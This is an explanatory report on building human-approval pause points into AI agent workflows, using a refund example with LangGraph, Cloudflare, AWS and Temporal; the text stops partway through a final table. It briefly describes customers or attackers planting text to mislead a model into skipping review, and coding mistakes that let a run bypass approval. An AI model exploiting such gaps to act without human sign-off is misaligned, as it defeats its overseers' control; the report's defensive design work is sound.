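# Pausing AI agent workflows for human approval: how pause points are built, where they belong and how well they work

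## What is a pause node, and why is it called a circuit breaker?

A pause node is a step in an automated workflow where the run stops until a person responds. Developers put one before a step they would rather not leave to software alone, such as sending money or deleting records. The person reviews the proposed action and approves, edits or rejects it, and then the run continues. Paper offices worked the same way when invoices waited for a manager's signature. Now, though, a language model can do much of the work before and after the approval, and nobody knows in advance which of its outputs will be wrong.

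Some engineers call this kind of stop a circuit breaker. The term comes from house wiring and was later used for web services. It only partly fits a pause node.

### Tool calls, agents and graphs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions ("look up an order", "send an email") that a developer describes to it beforehand. A *tool call* is the model's request to run one of these functions. The model writes the request as a structured block in its reply, and an ordinary program around the model reads the block, runs the function and returns the result. Because the program runs the function only after reading the request, a payment can still be stopped after the model has asked for it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the "harness" and includes constraints and control points among the things it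 supplies.

A *language-model agent* is, loosely, a language model with tools and a task, but people use the term inconsistently. In *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He recommends Anthropic's December 2024 post of the same name, which does define its terms. In that post, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang divide "agentic systems" into two kinds. In a *workflow*, models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the same distinction.

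People use "agent" for both kinds of system, so this report calls the second kind a *flexible agent*. It is a language model that chooses its next step and its tools during the run, with no fixed graph. It works in a loop in which the model calls a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model calls another, until the task is done or a limit ends the run. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

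A *workflow graph* is a workflow drawn as steps and permitted transitions, which the developer fixes before the run. LangGraph, a software library for building such programs, has a fairly standard vocabulary for the parts, which LangChain's *Graph API* sets out:

- The *shared state* is the data that all the steps can read and update, something like a form that travels with the case.
- A *node* is a step: a function that reads the state, does some work and returns an update. It may call a language model, or it may be plain code.
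- An *edge* is a transition that determines which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same place. A *conditional edge* runs a small function on the current state and picks the destination from the result.

Two virtual nodes, START and END, mark where a run enters the graph and where it finishes.

The line between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's list of workflows includes a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. The developer can't list these subtasks in advance because they depend on the input. Similarly, LangGraph can run one node many times when the number of repetitions is known only at run time. A graph can also contain a node in which an agent chooses its own steps for an hour. For placing a pause, what matters is whether the dangerous step has a known location in the graph.

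### A refund, step by step

Take an online shop that wants to automate refunds. Its workflow reads a customer's claim, checks the order, proposes a refund, pauses for a person and pays. In order, the nodes and edges are:

| Node | What happens there | What it adds to the shared state | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the claim | A language model extracts the facts from the customer's message | Order number, reason for the claim | Always node 2 |
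| 2. Check the order | Plain code looks the order up in the shop's database | Price paid, delivery date, earlier refunds | Always node 3 |
| 3. Propose a refund | A language model compares the claim with the order and the shop's rules | Proposed amount, short justification | Always node 4 |
| 4. Pause for a person | The run stops and an employee approves, edits or rejects the proposal | The decision, and a new amount if the employee changed it | Node 5 after an approval or an edit, END after a rejection |
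| 5. Pay | Plain code sends the amount to the payment provider | Payment reference | Always END |

Counting the edge from START to node 1, the graph has five nodes and seven edges. Only the two edges leaving node 4 are conditional, and the workflow chooses between them by checking the employee's decision.

Node 4 is the pause node. It comes just before the payment at node 5 because payment is an *irreversible action*, one whose outside effect the workflow can't undo. The first three nodes only read and draft, so a mistake such as misreading the order number at node 1 does no harm until node 5. A single stop at node 4 therefore gives a person the chance to catch errors from all three earlier steps, though the person may still miss them. The program has to save the state while it waits, since the employee may not answer until after the weekend.

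In LangGraph, a new value in the shared state overwrites the old one unless the developer chooses a different rule for merging updates. Suppose the model proposes 80 dollars and the employee changes the figure to 50. If both figures go into the same slot under the default rule, node 5 correctly pays 50, but the latest state no longer shows that the model proposed 80. A shop that wants to know how often its staff correct the model needs a separate slot for the employee's figure, or a merge rule that appends new values instead of replacing old ones.

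Refunds don't require this design. Anthropic considers customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents, and mentions refunds as an action such an agent can take through its tools. The agent could read the claim, ask the customer for a photograph, look up two other orders and pay the refund, in a sequence nobody set in advance. The shop that draws the graph gives up that flexibility so that it knows where in the process the payment happens.

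### From the fuse box to the web server

An electrical circuit breaker opens a circuit automatically "at a predetermined overload of current", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Firefighting of General and High-Energy In-Flight Fires* (2023). Overloads are dangerous because the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat, and hot wires inside a wall can start a fire. Nave's *Fuses and Breakers* describes how a breaker protects a typical household circuit, which has a limit of 20 amperes. Too much current heats a strip made of two metals, which bends and releases a spring-loaded switch. Because heating is slow, a small electromagnet pulls the strip down at once when a short circuit causes a large surge.

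Fuses did this job earlier by melting, so each worked only once. According to DevPath's *Circuit Breaker*, an online course page on the software pattern, some American householders replaced burnt fuses with penny-sized copper discs, which removed the protection altogether. A breaker can be switched back on once the danger has passed. The general principle, according to the course page, is that one subsystem fails so that the whole house doesn't.

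Software engineers borrowed the idea for calls between servers. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing it. Nygard was concerned with retry loops, in which code calls a remote service, fails, and immediately calls again. In his 2008 slides, *Failure Comes in Flavors*, he argues that a remote service that breaks tends to stay broken for minutes or even hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail as well. The retries also tie up the caller, add load to a service that is already failing, and make the user wait longer for the same error message.

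His remedy is a wrapper around the risky call that counts failures and, after too many, stops passing calls through. In Fowler's version the wrapper has three states. Write *n* for the number of failures since the last success, *N* for the threshold, *t* for the time since the last failure and *T* for the waiting time:

- **Closed**, when *n* < *N*. Calls go through. A success sets *n* back to zero.
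- **Open**, when *n* ≥ *N* and *t* ≤ *T*. Every call returns an error at once, and the service gets no traffic.
- **Half-open**, when *n* ≥ *N* and *t* > *T*. The wrapper lets a call through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes; if it fails, the wait starts again.

Fowler's sample code sets *N* to 5 and *T* to a tenth of a second, which are toy values. A more elaborate breaker might trip at a 50 per cent failure rate, or tolerate ten timeouts but only three refused connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures that occur within a set period, and says the wait gives the system time to fix the problem.

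Circuit breaker terms can be confusing at first because "closed" means that everything works. *Distributed Application Architecture Patterns*, a catalogue of designs for systems spread over several machines, keeps the name for the intuition it gives but warns that the terms can mislead software developers. Using the name for a step where a person approves refunds can add to the confusion.

### How far the comparison goes

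Parts of the circuit breaker analogy fit well. A breaker and a pause node both sit in the path of the danger and act before the damage is done, and neither relies on the thing it guards against working correctly. Both also allow work to resume, which a blown fuse does not. A pause node resets more like an electrical breaker than a software one. Fowler notes that a simple breaker needs someone to reset it, which is reasonable in a building, while a software breaker can test the service and reset itself. A pause node has no such test, so it needs a person every time.

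A pause node differs from a circuit breaker in what triggers it. A breaker trips on a fault, whereas a pause node stops a run at a place someone chose months earlier, even when nothing is wrong. In the refund workflow, node 4 stops every claim, including the ones the model got right. That makes it a switch by the standard of a 2014 FAA circular, since replaced, which Code7700's *Circuit Breakers* quotes. The circular says that breakers should not serve as on/off switches for day-to-day operation, because their job is to protect against overload.

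A pause therefore carries less information than a tripped breaker. The FAA treats several breakers tripping together in an aircraft as a possible sign of hidden damage, but when the refund workflow stops at node 4, the employee learns only that a refund has reached that node. To judge whether something is wrong, the employee has to read the proposal and the order carefully.

The half-open state also has no good counterpart in a pause node. In that state, a circuit breaker tests whether a service has recovered by sending it a real call. This is harmless enough if the call only fetches a delivery date, but a trial refund would pay out real money.

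A sensible shop would use both a circuit breaker and a pause node, since they handle different problems. If the payment provider goes down, a breaker around the call inside node 5 trips after a few timeouts, and approved refunds go into a queue until the provider recovers. Fowler suggests the same treatment for credit card authorizations. The pause node stops every refund for approval, whether or not the provider is working.

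### Three devices under one name

In writing about agents, "circuit breaker" can mean any of three devices, and the differences matter in practice. (Machine-learning researchers also use "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method, which makes a model's internal processing break off course when it starts to produce harmful output.)

The *pause node* stops each run that reaches it and waits for an answer. A *conditional pause* is a pause node that a run reaches only when a condition is met. In the refund workflow, the shop could replace the edge from node 3 to node 4 with a conditional edge that leads to the employee if the proposed amount is above 100 dollars and straight to payment otherwise. This looks more like a circuit breaker because it has a threshold, but crossing the threshold doesn't mean that something has malfunctioned. The shop wants a person to see refunds above 100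 dollars, though most of them may be fine.

A *stop rule* halts a run after a set number of failures, refusals, steps or dollars. The run ends without asking anyone, and whatever happens next has to start from outside it. LangGraph has a built-in cap on the number of rounds of execution in a run, and LangChain gives the current default as 10,007. That cap will eventually end an endless loop, but it is far too high to protect a shop's money. The stop rule most closely resembles an electrical circuit breaker, since it trips when something has gone wrong or gone on too long. However, its count normally covers a single run, while one software circuit breaker around a payment provider can count timeouts across all customers' refunds.

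*Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) combines stopping and pausing in one mechanism. Before each tool call, code outside the model decides whether to allow the call, pause (for a person's approval, for example) or halt the run. The article is a design proposal with a short sample program and no measurements. Its logic is sound enough, but the sample shows how easily a fault detector can be mistaken for an approval step. The program computes a risk score from the time, tool calls and tokens (units of text) used so far, the number of write operations, and suspicious phrases like those attackers plant in documents to hijack a model. It pauses at 0.60 and halts at 0.80. The score also includes a term for sensitive data such as passwords, but any match halts the run before the program computes the score.

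The remaining weights add up to 0.75, so the score alone can't trigger a halt. Without any suspicious phrases, the score can't exceed 0.55, which is below the threshold for a pause. An ordinary refund run that stays within its budgets would therefore pay out any amount without a person seeing it, even though Ugbomeh lists payments among the actions that should require escalation. A shop that wants an employee to look at refunds has to add a separate rule that pauses the run before the payment.

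## How does a workflow stop, wait for days and continue?

The refund program could keep running all weekend while it waits for the employee, but a server restart would then lose the claim. LangGraph instead saves the state and ends the run at the pause, then starts a second run from the saved state when the answer comes. It's easy to make serious mistakes by forgetting that these are two separate runs.

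### One pause in LangGraph

A node pauses by calling a function named `interrupt()`. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the current guide to the feature, this requires a *checkpointer*, the component that saves the state, and a *thread ID*, the label under which it saves it. At node 4 of the refund workflow, the pause then goes like this:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a *payload*, which is the material for the employee: the proposed 80 dollars, the justification and the order. The payload has to be simple data such as text, numbers and lists.
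2. The call raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. The exception breaks off the node's code, and LangGraph catches it.
3. The checkpointer saves the state under the thread ID, say "claim-1042".
4. Control returns to the program that started the graph, along with the payload. That program shows the employee a form or sends an email.
5. The graph waits. LangGraph sets no limit on how long.
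6. When the employee answers, the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume=...)`, with the answer in place of the dots.
7. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs node 4 again. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of raising an exception, and the run goes on to the payment or to END.

If the program uses a new thread ID at step 6, it starts a new thread with an empty state, and the claim stays paused in the original thread.

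The interface has changed enough that old tutorials can mislead. In September 2025, LangChain had just deprecated `NodeInterrupt`, an earlier way of pausing. LangChain's examples then named the answers "accept" and "response", where the current ones use "approve" and "respond". Since LangGraph 1.2.12, a node can also attach a description of the form the answer must take. If the employee types "fifty" where a number belongs, the call fails and the program can send a corrected answer to the same thread. This only works if the developer writes the description as a typed class, because LangGraph accepts a plain JSON schema but doesn't check answers against it.

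### Why the node starts again from its first line

A checkpoint contains the shared state, the name of the next node, the time, a link to the previous checkpoint and any open pauses. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves one after each *super-step*, a round in which every node that is due runs, in parallel if there are several. The refund workflow runs one node per round, so by the time node 4 pauses, the thread has five checkpoints: an empty one, one with the customer's claim, and one after each of nodes 1 to 3.

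The latest of these lists node 4 as the next node but doesn't record how far it had got. The exception in step 2 discarded the node's temporary variables and its place in the code. LangGraph can only continue from the last boundary it saved, so it runs the whole node again and supplies the employee's answer when the code reaches `interrupt()`. If the paused graph is running inside a node of a larger graph, that outer node also starts again.

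How long a pause survives depends on where the checkpointer saves the state. LangGraph's in-memory checkpointer is for experiments, because it loses everything when the process ends. LangChain suggests a database such as Postgres for real use. LangGraph also has three durability settings, which trade speed against safety. All three save the state at a human pause, so they differ mainly in how much work survives a crash between pauses.

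### How a restart pays a refund twice

Suppose the shop puts the approval, the payment and the customer's email into one node, with a question before each action:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    if interrupt("Approve this refund?"):
        pay(state["amount"])
        if interrupt("Approve this email?"):
            send_email(state["email"])
```

The code looks sensible, and the payment does come after an approval. But for an 80-dollar refund it runs like this:

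| Run | What the node does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stops at the first question | 0 dollars |
| Employee approves the refund | Starts again, gets the approval, pays, stops at the second question | 80 dollars |
| Employee approves the email | Starts again, gets the saved approval, **pays again**, gets the second approval, sends the email | 160 dollars |

LangGraph saves the answers the employee has already given, but nothing in this node records that the payment has happened. A node that pays before its only `interrupt()` is even worse, because it pays 80 dollars before anyone has looked at the claim and another 80 when the employee answers, even if the answer is no. In LangChain's own, milder example of the mistake, a node writes a "pending approval" entry to a log and then pauses, so every resume adds a duplicate entry.

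The simplest fix is to make the payment in a later node, as the original refund workflow does. Node 5 doesn't start until node 4 has finished, so resuming from the pause can't repeat the payment. The email goes into its own node, with a separate pause before it if the shop wants one.

The payment can still go out twice if the server crashes after the provider has sent the money but before LangGraph has saved the result of node 5, because a retry runs node 5 again. The other repair, an *idempotency key*, prevents this. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Payments aren't idempotent by default, but many payment providers accept a unique label, the key, with each request and ignore repeats that carry the same one.

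The label, or key, has to stay the same when the code runs again. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, written for Amazon's system for resumable programs, warns that a key created outside a saved step changes on replay, so the provider treats the retry as a new payment. In the refund workflow, node 3 could create the key and store it in the shared state, which the checkpoint saves. If the retry returns a "duplicate request" error, AWS advises treating the error as a success, since the first attempt probably went through.

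A shop should use both repairs. The key alone would stop the double payment in the faulty node, but it wouldn't stop a node from paying before anyone has approved. For nodes that do several things, LangGraph also lets the developer wrap each operation in a *task*. On resuming, LangGraph reuses the saved result of a finished task, but it reruns a task that started and didn't finish, so LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends idempotency keys there as well.

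Some services accept no key. For these, AWS offers an "at-most-once" setting, which records the start of a step before running it and doesn't run it again after an interruption. The developer also has to switch off automatic retries. A crash just before the charge can still mean that no charge is made, so AWS's claim that the step runs exactly once is slightly too strong. After a crash, someone has to check with the provider whether the charge went through.

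### Other traps in the restart

When a node has several questions, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by position. If the code asks a question on the first run but skips it on the second, later questions get the wrong answers. LangChain therefore advises against asking questions conditionally or in a loop over a list that might change during the wait.

Error handling can cancel the pause. Programmers often wrap risky code in a block that catches every exception, so that the program doesn't crash. `interrupt()` pauses the workflow by raising an exception, so such a block catches that exception too, and the node continues without human approval.

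Validating input inside the node can also cause problems. The September 2025 documentation showed a loop that repeats a question until the answer is valid. LangChain now warns against this because each resume replays every earlier attempt, so the first resume replays one, the second replays two, and so on. It calls the growth exponential, but by its own count the total is quadratic (ten resumes replay 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 attempts). The recommended design asks once each time the node runs, saves any error message in the shared state, and uses a conditional edge to return to the same node if the answer is invalid.

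### Breakpoints outside the node

LangGraph has a second way to stop, the *static breakpoint*. The developer names a node when building or starting the graph, and the run stops just before or after that node. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a library for building graphs in Go, also lets developers stop a run before named nodes or interrupt it from inside one.

Static breakpoints avoid the restart problem because they stop the workflow between two nodes, leaving no half-finished code to repeat. LangChain still recommends them only for debugging. A breakpoint comes with no question for the reviewer, and the program resumes the workflow with an empty input, which means "continue". An employee who wants to reject a refund has no way to enter that decision unless someone builds a separate way to edit the saved state. A breakpoint also stops the workflow every time it reaches the node, whereas a pause with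 `interrupt()` can depend on the refund amount.

### Four answers and where they lead

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made approval component for agents that accepts four answers, and the developer chooses which of them each tool allows. The refund workflow can use the same answers, but the routing differs. A fixed graph has an edge for each answer, while a flexible agent's model chooses the next step based on the outcome.

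| Answer | Proposed action | Route in the refund workflow | What a flexible agent's model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs as proposed | Node 5 | The tool's result |
| Edit | Runs with the employee's changes | Node 5, with the new amount | The result, after a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
| Reject | Doesn't run | END | An error message, with the reason if there is one |
| Respond | Doesn't run; the employee's text stands in for the result | None from node 4 | The employee's text, as a successful result |

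"Respond" is for questions such as "Does the shop refund worn shoes?", where the employee's reply is the result. The refund workflow would need a separate pause node for such questions, with an edge leading back to node 3. Using "respond" to refuse an action is dangerous, because if an employee answers a refund request with "not this one", the model gets a message that counts as a successful refund and may well tell the customer that the money is on its way.

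If a reviewer changes a proposed refund from 80 dollars to 50, the model may treat the result as an error and try again. To prevent this, LangChain adds the note about the replaced call, which also includes an instruction not to repeat the original. LangChain still advises reviewers to keep their edits small. The refund workflow doesn't have this problem because no model runs after node 4.

The approval component can also pause conditionally, using a test on the tool call such as "amount above 100 dollars". This test runs again when the agent resumes. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 150 dollars on Friday, a manager raises the limit to 200 over the weekend, and an employee rejects the refund on Monday. Because 150 dollars no longer needs approval under the new limit, the tool runs and the rejection has no effect. LangChain warns that the test must give the same result both times, but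 a test that reads the current limit from a settings page can give a different result even if the code hasn't changed. A conditional edge in a workflow graph is safer. The workflow evaluates it before the pause, the checkpoint records node 4 as the next node, and the run resumes from there even if the limit has changed.

### A policy-review workflow

Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, give a complete example of a conditional pause. A user asks a workplace policy question, such as whether the company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. The workflow has five nodes:

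1. *Draft*: write an answer, with the relevant policy passages in the state.
2. *Risk score*: rate the question's risk.
3. *Interrupt*: pause, and show a reviewer the draft, the risk level and the passages.
4. *Feedback*: apply the reviewer's comments.
5. *Finalize*: write the final answer and a record of the decision.

A conditional edge after the risk score leads to the reviewer if the risk is high or if someone has set a flag that forces a review. Otherwise it leads straight to the final answer. The dismissal question scores high, so the workflow pauses. The function that chooses the route is a few lines of ordinary code. Pearson and colleagues recommend this because a developer can then test the route without running the model.

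They warn that without the checkpointer, a high-risk case can't finish after the interruption because it has no saved state to return to. They also warn that without the review step, the workflow still reports "completed", but the decision record may no longer match what a reviewer would have approved. I find the second failure more worrying because a case that never finishes will at least attract attention.

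The sample code stores whether the reviewer approved and sensibly treats a missing answer as a rejection. But the edges after the pause are all unconditional, so a rejected draft goes to the final node just like an approved one. Any difference in treatment has to come from code inside the nodes, where it's harder to see than an edge in the graph. The paper is a design guide and reports no measurements of accuracy or cost, so it shows that the pattern can be built but not that reviewers catch bad answers.

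If a person approves something elsewhere and the workflow never has to resume, Pearson and colleagues think an ordinary queue or ticket system is simpler than a workflow that can pause and continue.

### How other systems wait

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes another way to divide the work. A workflow calls `waitForApproval()` and can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running. In Cloudflare's example, one named step validates an expense claim, the workflow waits for approval, and another named step processes the claim using the earlier validation result. The processing comes after the approval, as the payment does in node 5.

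AWS also builds programs from named steps, but it resumes them by *replay*. The program runs again, using the saved results of finished steps and repeating any code outside the steps. An interrupted step also runs again, unless the developer has chosen the at-most-once setting. For waits, AWS's *Best practices* lists callbacks with timeouts, where an outside system reports back before a deadline.

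Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, can run a LangGraph graph inside its own system. In Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, the developer chooses whether each node runs as an *Activity*, with its own timeout and retry rules, or directly inside the workflow, where its code must be deterministic (do the same thing every time it runs). A payment depends on the outside world, so it belongs in an Activity. Because Activities can retry, the payment needs an idempotency key there too.

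For someone writing the refund workflow, the main difference is how much code runs again. LangGraph reruns one node, while AWS reruns everything outside the saved steps. None of these systems can detect whether a payment provider has already acted on an interrupted request, so the workflow needs the key on any of them.

### Several pauses at once

A shop that receives 300 claims over a weekend has 300 paused runs on Monday. This is the easy case, because each claim has its own thread ID and employees can answer in any order. They still need a list of what is waiting. Cloudflare's example keeps one that records each request's description, requester and time. It also has a field for the amount, which the sample code sets to zero as a placeholder, so a developer who copies the code should change that line first.

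When a run needs several approvals at once, the program must match each answer to the right request. Suppose a flexible agent proposes two refunds for the same purchase in one turn, 30 dollars for a torn shirt and 50 for missing shoes. By default, LangChain's approval component puts both into a single pause and requires a list of answers in the same order. If the employee approves only one refund and the program mixes up the order, it pays the one the employee rejected. A newer mode opens a separate pause with its own ID for each tool call, and the program attaches each answer to the matching ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

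The newer mode can also go wrong when the program sends several answers together. If the employee approves the 30-dollar refund but enters an invalid amount for the shoes, the 30-dollar refund can go out while its pause still shows as open. An employee who sees it on the list and approves it again pays the refund twice. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

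### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely, so a team that wants a deadline has to enforce it separately, for example with a daily job that looks for claims older than a week. Cloudflare's `waitForApproval()` accepts a timeout, which its examples set to seven days. Another Cloudflare example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours, checking each time that the workflow is still waiting.

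Those hours include nights and weekends, when employees may not be working. If a claim arrives on Friday at 5 p.m., the reminder goes out at 9 p.m. and the manager is notified on Saturday at 5 p.m., quite possibly before anyone has had any working time to look at it. A shop would do better to count only working hours and to name a substitute for each reviewer who goes on holiday.

A workflow also has to check a late approval against current conditions. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause and confirming that the permission is still valid.

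When the deadline passes without an answer, the workflow should normally do nothing, because nobody has approved the refund. A delayed refund can still be paid the next day, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. If the workflow paid on expiry, then the more requests overworked staff received, the more refunds would be paid without anyone reading them.

This default has a cost, and a small calculation shows when it's too high. Let *p* be the chance that an expired proposal is wrong, *L* the loss from carrying out a wrong one, and *D* the loss from not carrying out a right one. Doing nothing is better on average when

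*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose an 80-dollar refund has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong (all figures here are invented). Paying it loses 0.05 × 80 = 4 dollars on average. If delaying a valid refund costs the shop 2 dollars in goodwill, doing nothing costs 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 dollars on average, so it is the better default. If the customer instead complains to the bank and the dispute costs 10 dollars, doing nothing costs 9.50 dollars on average, and paying is better. The chance of error, *p*, is hard to know because reviewers may put off the doubtful claims, which would make expired proposals wrong more often than the rest.

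The default does the most harm when the effects of a delay can't be undone. A bank that needs approval to block a stolen card loses money every hour that nobody answers, and a company can miss a legal deadline because a form sat in a queue. In these cases, it helps to choose an interim action that someone can reverse, such as freezing the card until someone has reviewed the case. If there is no such action, the request needs a reviewer who is on duty.

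An expired claim should have its own edge in the workflow, which records that nobody made a decision and sends the claim to a person who can still pay it. If expired claims follow the rejection route and the shop later adds an automatic refusal email there, customers will get an email falsely implying that someone considered their claim and refused it.

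## Which tasks and which steps suit a planned pause?

Every pause takes someone's time and holds up the work, and it protects only the steps the developer knew about when drawing the graph. A pause is still worthwhile for some tasks, but for others it's the wrong design, however well it works.

### What the task has to be like

Four conditions matter most:

- The task recurs in a known form. Someone has to draw the graph before the first run, which only pays off over many runs. Repetition also teaches reviewers what a normal case looks like.
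- Its irreversible actions are few and identifiable. In the refund workflow, only the payment is irreversible. If any of thirty steps might be the dangerous one, the designer has to pause at all of them or guess.
- The evidence fits on a reviewer's screen. A reviewer who would need two hours to check a proposal and has two minutes can only judge whether it looks plausible.
- The work can wait for as long as a reviewer normally takes to answer.

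| Task | Known form | Few, identifiable irreversible actions | Evidence fits on a screen | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing an article | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Merging code | Yes | Yes | Only for small changes | Yes |
| Dismissing an employee | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Open-ended research | No | Few, but hard to locate | No | Yes |
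| Live incident response | Partly | No | Rarely | No |

Refunds meet all four conditions. The claim, the order and the proposed amount fit on one form, and a day's delay does little harm beyond annoying the customer.

Publishing suits a planned pause nearly as well, because everything before publication is a draft. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a template from n8n, a platform where people build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Someone submits a form, a language model improves the text, and the workflow sends an approval request by Slack or email. The workflow has separate routes for "approved", "rejected" and "timed out", and requests that time out go to a manager. The reviewer can read a short post in full before approving it. A long article full of figures is harder to check, because the sources for the figures don't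 fit on the screen with the text.

Merging code means adding a change to the shared version of a program. The reviewer sees the changed lines and the test results, which are enough to judge a 40-line change but not a 4,000-line one. A programmer can undo a merge with another merge, so a merge hardly needs a pause unless it triggers a release. A faulty release can permanently lose customer data within minutes. Many teams release every merged change to the live site automatically, so their pause belongs before the merge. A team that releases by hand could put the pause before the release instead.

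Dismissing an employee involves one obvious irreversible step and can nearly always wait. But the evidence may consist of years of work, several people's accounts and a dispute about what a manager promised. A form with a summary and an "approve" button leaves out most of this. The pause can still be useful if the reviewer treats it as the start of an inquiry and has the time and authority to conduct one.

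Open-ended research doesn't meet the first three conditions. An agent investigating why sales fell in one region might search the web, query three databases and write its own analysis program, in an order nobody could have specified beforehand. Its report might rest on 200 documents. A planned pause can still suit part of the task. A developer can put the agent inside a single node, give it only tools for reading and drafting, and pause before anyone publishes or acts on the report. The reviewer still can't check all 200 documents, but the irreversible step now has a fixed place in the workflow.

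Incident response, such as restoring a crashed website or stopping an intruder, is poorly suited to a planned pause, mainly because the damage grows with every minute spent looking for a reviewer. The possible actions also depend on what has gone wrong, and several can be destructive. As with the stolen card, the software can take reversible measures at once, such as switching to a backup server, and leave actions such as wiping a disk to a reviewer on duty.

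### Sorting the steps

Once a task qualifies, the designer has to choose which of its steps get a pause. Four properties of a step help with this:

- *Reversibility* is often a matter of degree. Deleting a file is reversible if a recent backup exists. A published claim is only partly reversible, because taking the page down doesn't reach people who have already read it.
- *Value at risk* is how much a wrong action can cost.
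- *People affected* covers who bears the harm and how badly. A dismissal affects one person severely, while a wrong delivery estimate affects one person slightly.
- *Reach* is how far the effect spreads before anyone can stop it. The same sentence has little reach in an email to a colleague and a great deal in a newsletter to 200,000 customers.

A step can rate well on one property and badly on another, so a designer shouldn't just add up the ratings. An 80-dollar refund is irreversible but small, and a newsletter costs almost nothing to send but can do a lot of damage. One very bad rating can be enough to justify a pause.

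| Step | Reversible? | Value at risk | People affected | Reach | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | None | None | None | Run |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | None | None | One colleague | Run |
| Pay an 80-dollar refund | No | Low | One, slightly | One customer | Run, with spot checks |
| Pay a 5,000-dollar refund | No | High | One | One customer | Pause |
| Send the newsletter | No | Medium | Many, slightly | All customers | Pause |
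| Dismiss an employee | Partly | High | One, severely | One family or team | Pause, with a full inquiry |

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes a similar sorting scheme in its Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommended practices for agents. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* combines fixed facts about an action (its type and what it touches) with signals from the moment of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. As a baseline, read-only actions need no approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

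AWS wants plain code to do this sorting. A customer's message can mislead a language model that reads it. For example, a fraudster could write that the claim is routine and needs no review. The model may still suggest a risk level, as long as fixed rules check it. In the refund workflow, a rule could count the refunds a customer has received this month, so that a 500-dollar claim split into six smaller ones still reaches a reviewer.

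For routine actions, AWS also allows *standing approvals*, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it run without further review. A shop might approve refunds of up to 20 dollars for parcels the courier has reported lost, but approving all refunds would leave the reviewer none to check. AWS advises keeping each approval narrow and revocable, and either excluding riskier actions or having someone regularly reconfirm their approval.

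The baseline has two weak points. Reading can cause harm, because an agent that looks up a customer's medical complaint on an outside website irreversibly discloses it. Requiring approval for every low-risk write could also create the problem AWS itself warns about, where reviewers who get too many requests approve them without looking. AWS gives no measurements to support the tiers, so a team should treat them as a starting point and adjust them to its own circumstances.

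A workflow that pauses only for cases that look doubtful can miss errors. Another n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe reads invoices with a language model, repairs badly formatted output, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. It sends only the ambiguous cases to a person. If the software misreads 1,900 dollars as 7,900 on a new supplier's invoice, the result can still pass all these checks. That may be acceptable in a workflow that only keeps records, because someone can correct a record later. If the same workflow also paid the invoices, it would need a pause based on the amount as well.

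### When a pause pays for itself

The sorting gives a rough order of priority but doesn't show where to draw the line. A small calculation can, by comparing the average result with and without a pause. Let

- *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong,
- *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead,
- *V* the value of a right action,
- *r* the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop,
- *f* the share of right actions that they wrongly reject, and
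- *c* the cost of one review, including the delay.

Without a pause, every right action earns *V* and every wrong one loses *L*, so the average result is

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*.

With a pause, the share 1 − *f* of the right actions and the share 1 − *r* of the wrong ones still go ahead, and every case costs *c*:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *V* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* − *c*.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *p* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V* − *c*. The pause pays when this is above zero, that is, when

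***p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*.**

The left side is the loss that reviewers prevent on average, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the value lost when they reject good proposals.

In this example, with figures assumed for simplicity, 2 per cent of a company's proposed actions are wrong, a review costs 6 dollars, reviewers wrongly reject 1 per cent of correct actions, and a correct action is worth 100 dollars. The right-hand side is then 6 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 6.98 dollars per case. The left-hand side depends on the stakes and on how good the reviewers are. The table uses an optimistic catch rate of 90 per cent and a rate of 13.6 per cent, which matches a low rate that researchers have measured.

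| Loss from a wrong action | Share of wrong actions stopped | Loss prevented per case | Cost per case | Does the pause pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 90% | 90.00 dollars | 6.98 dollars | Yes |
| 5,000 dollars | 13.6% | 13.60 dollars | 6.98 dollars | Yes |
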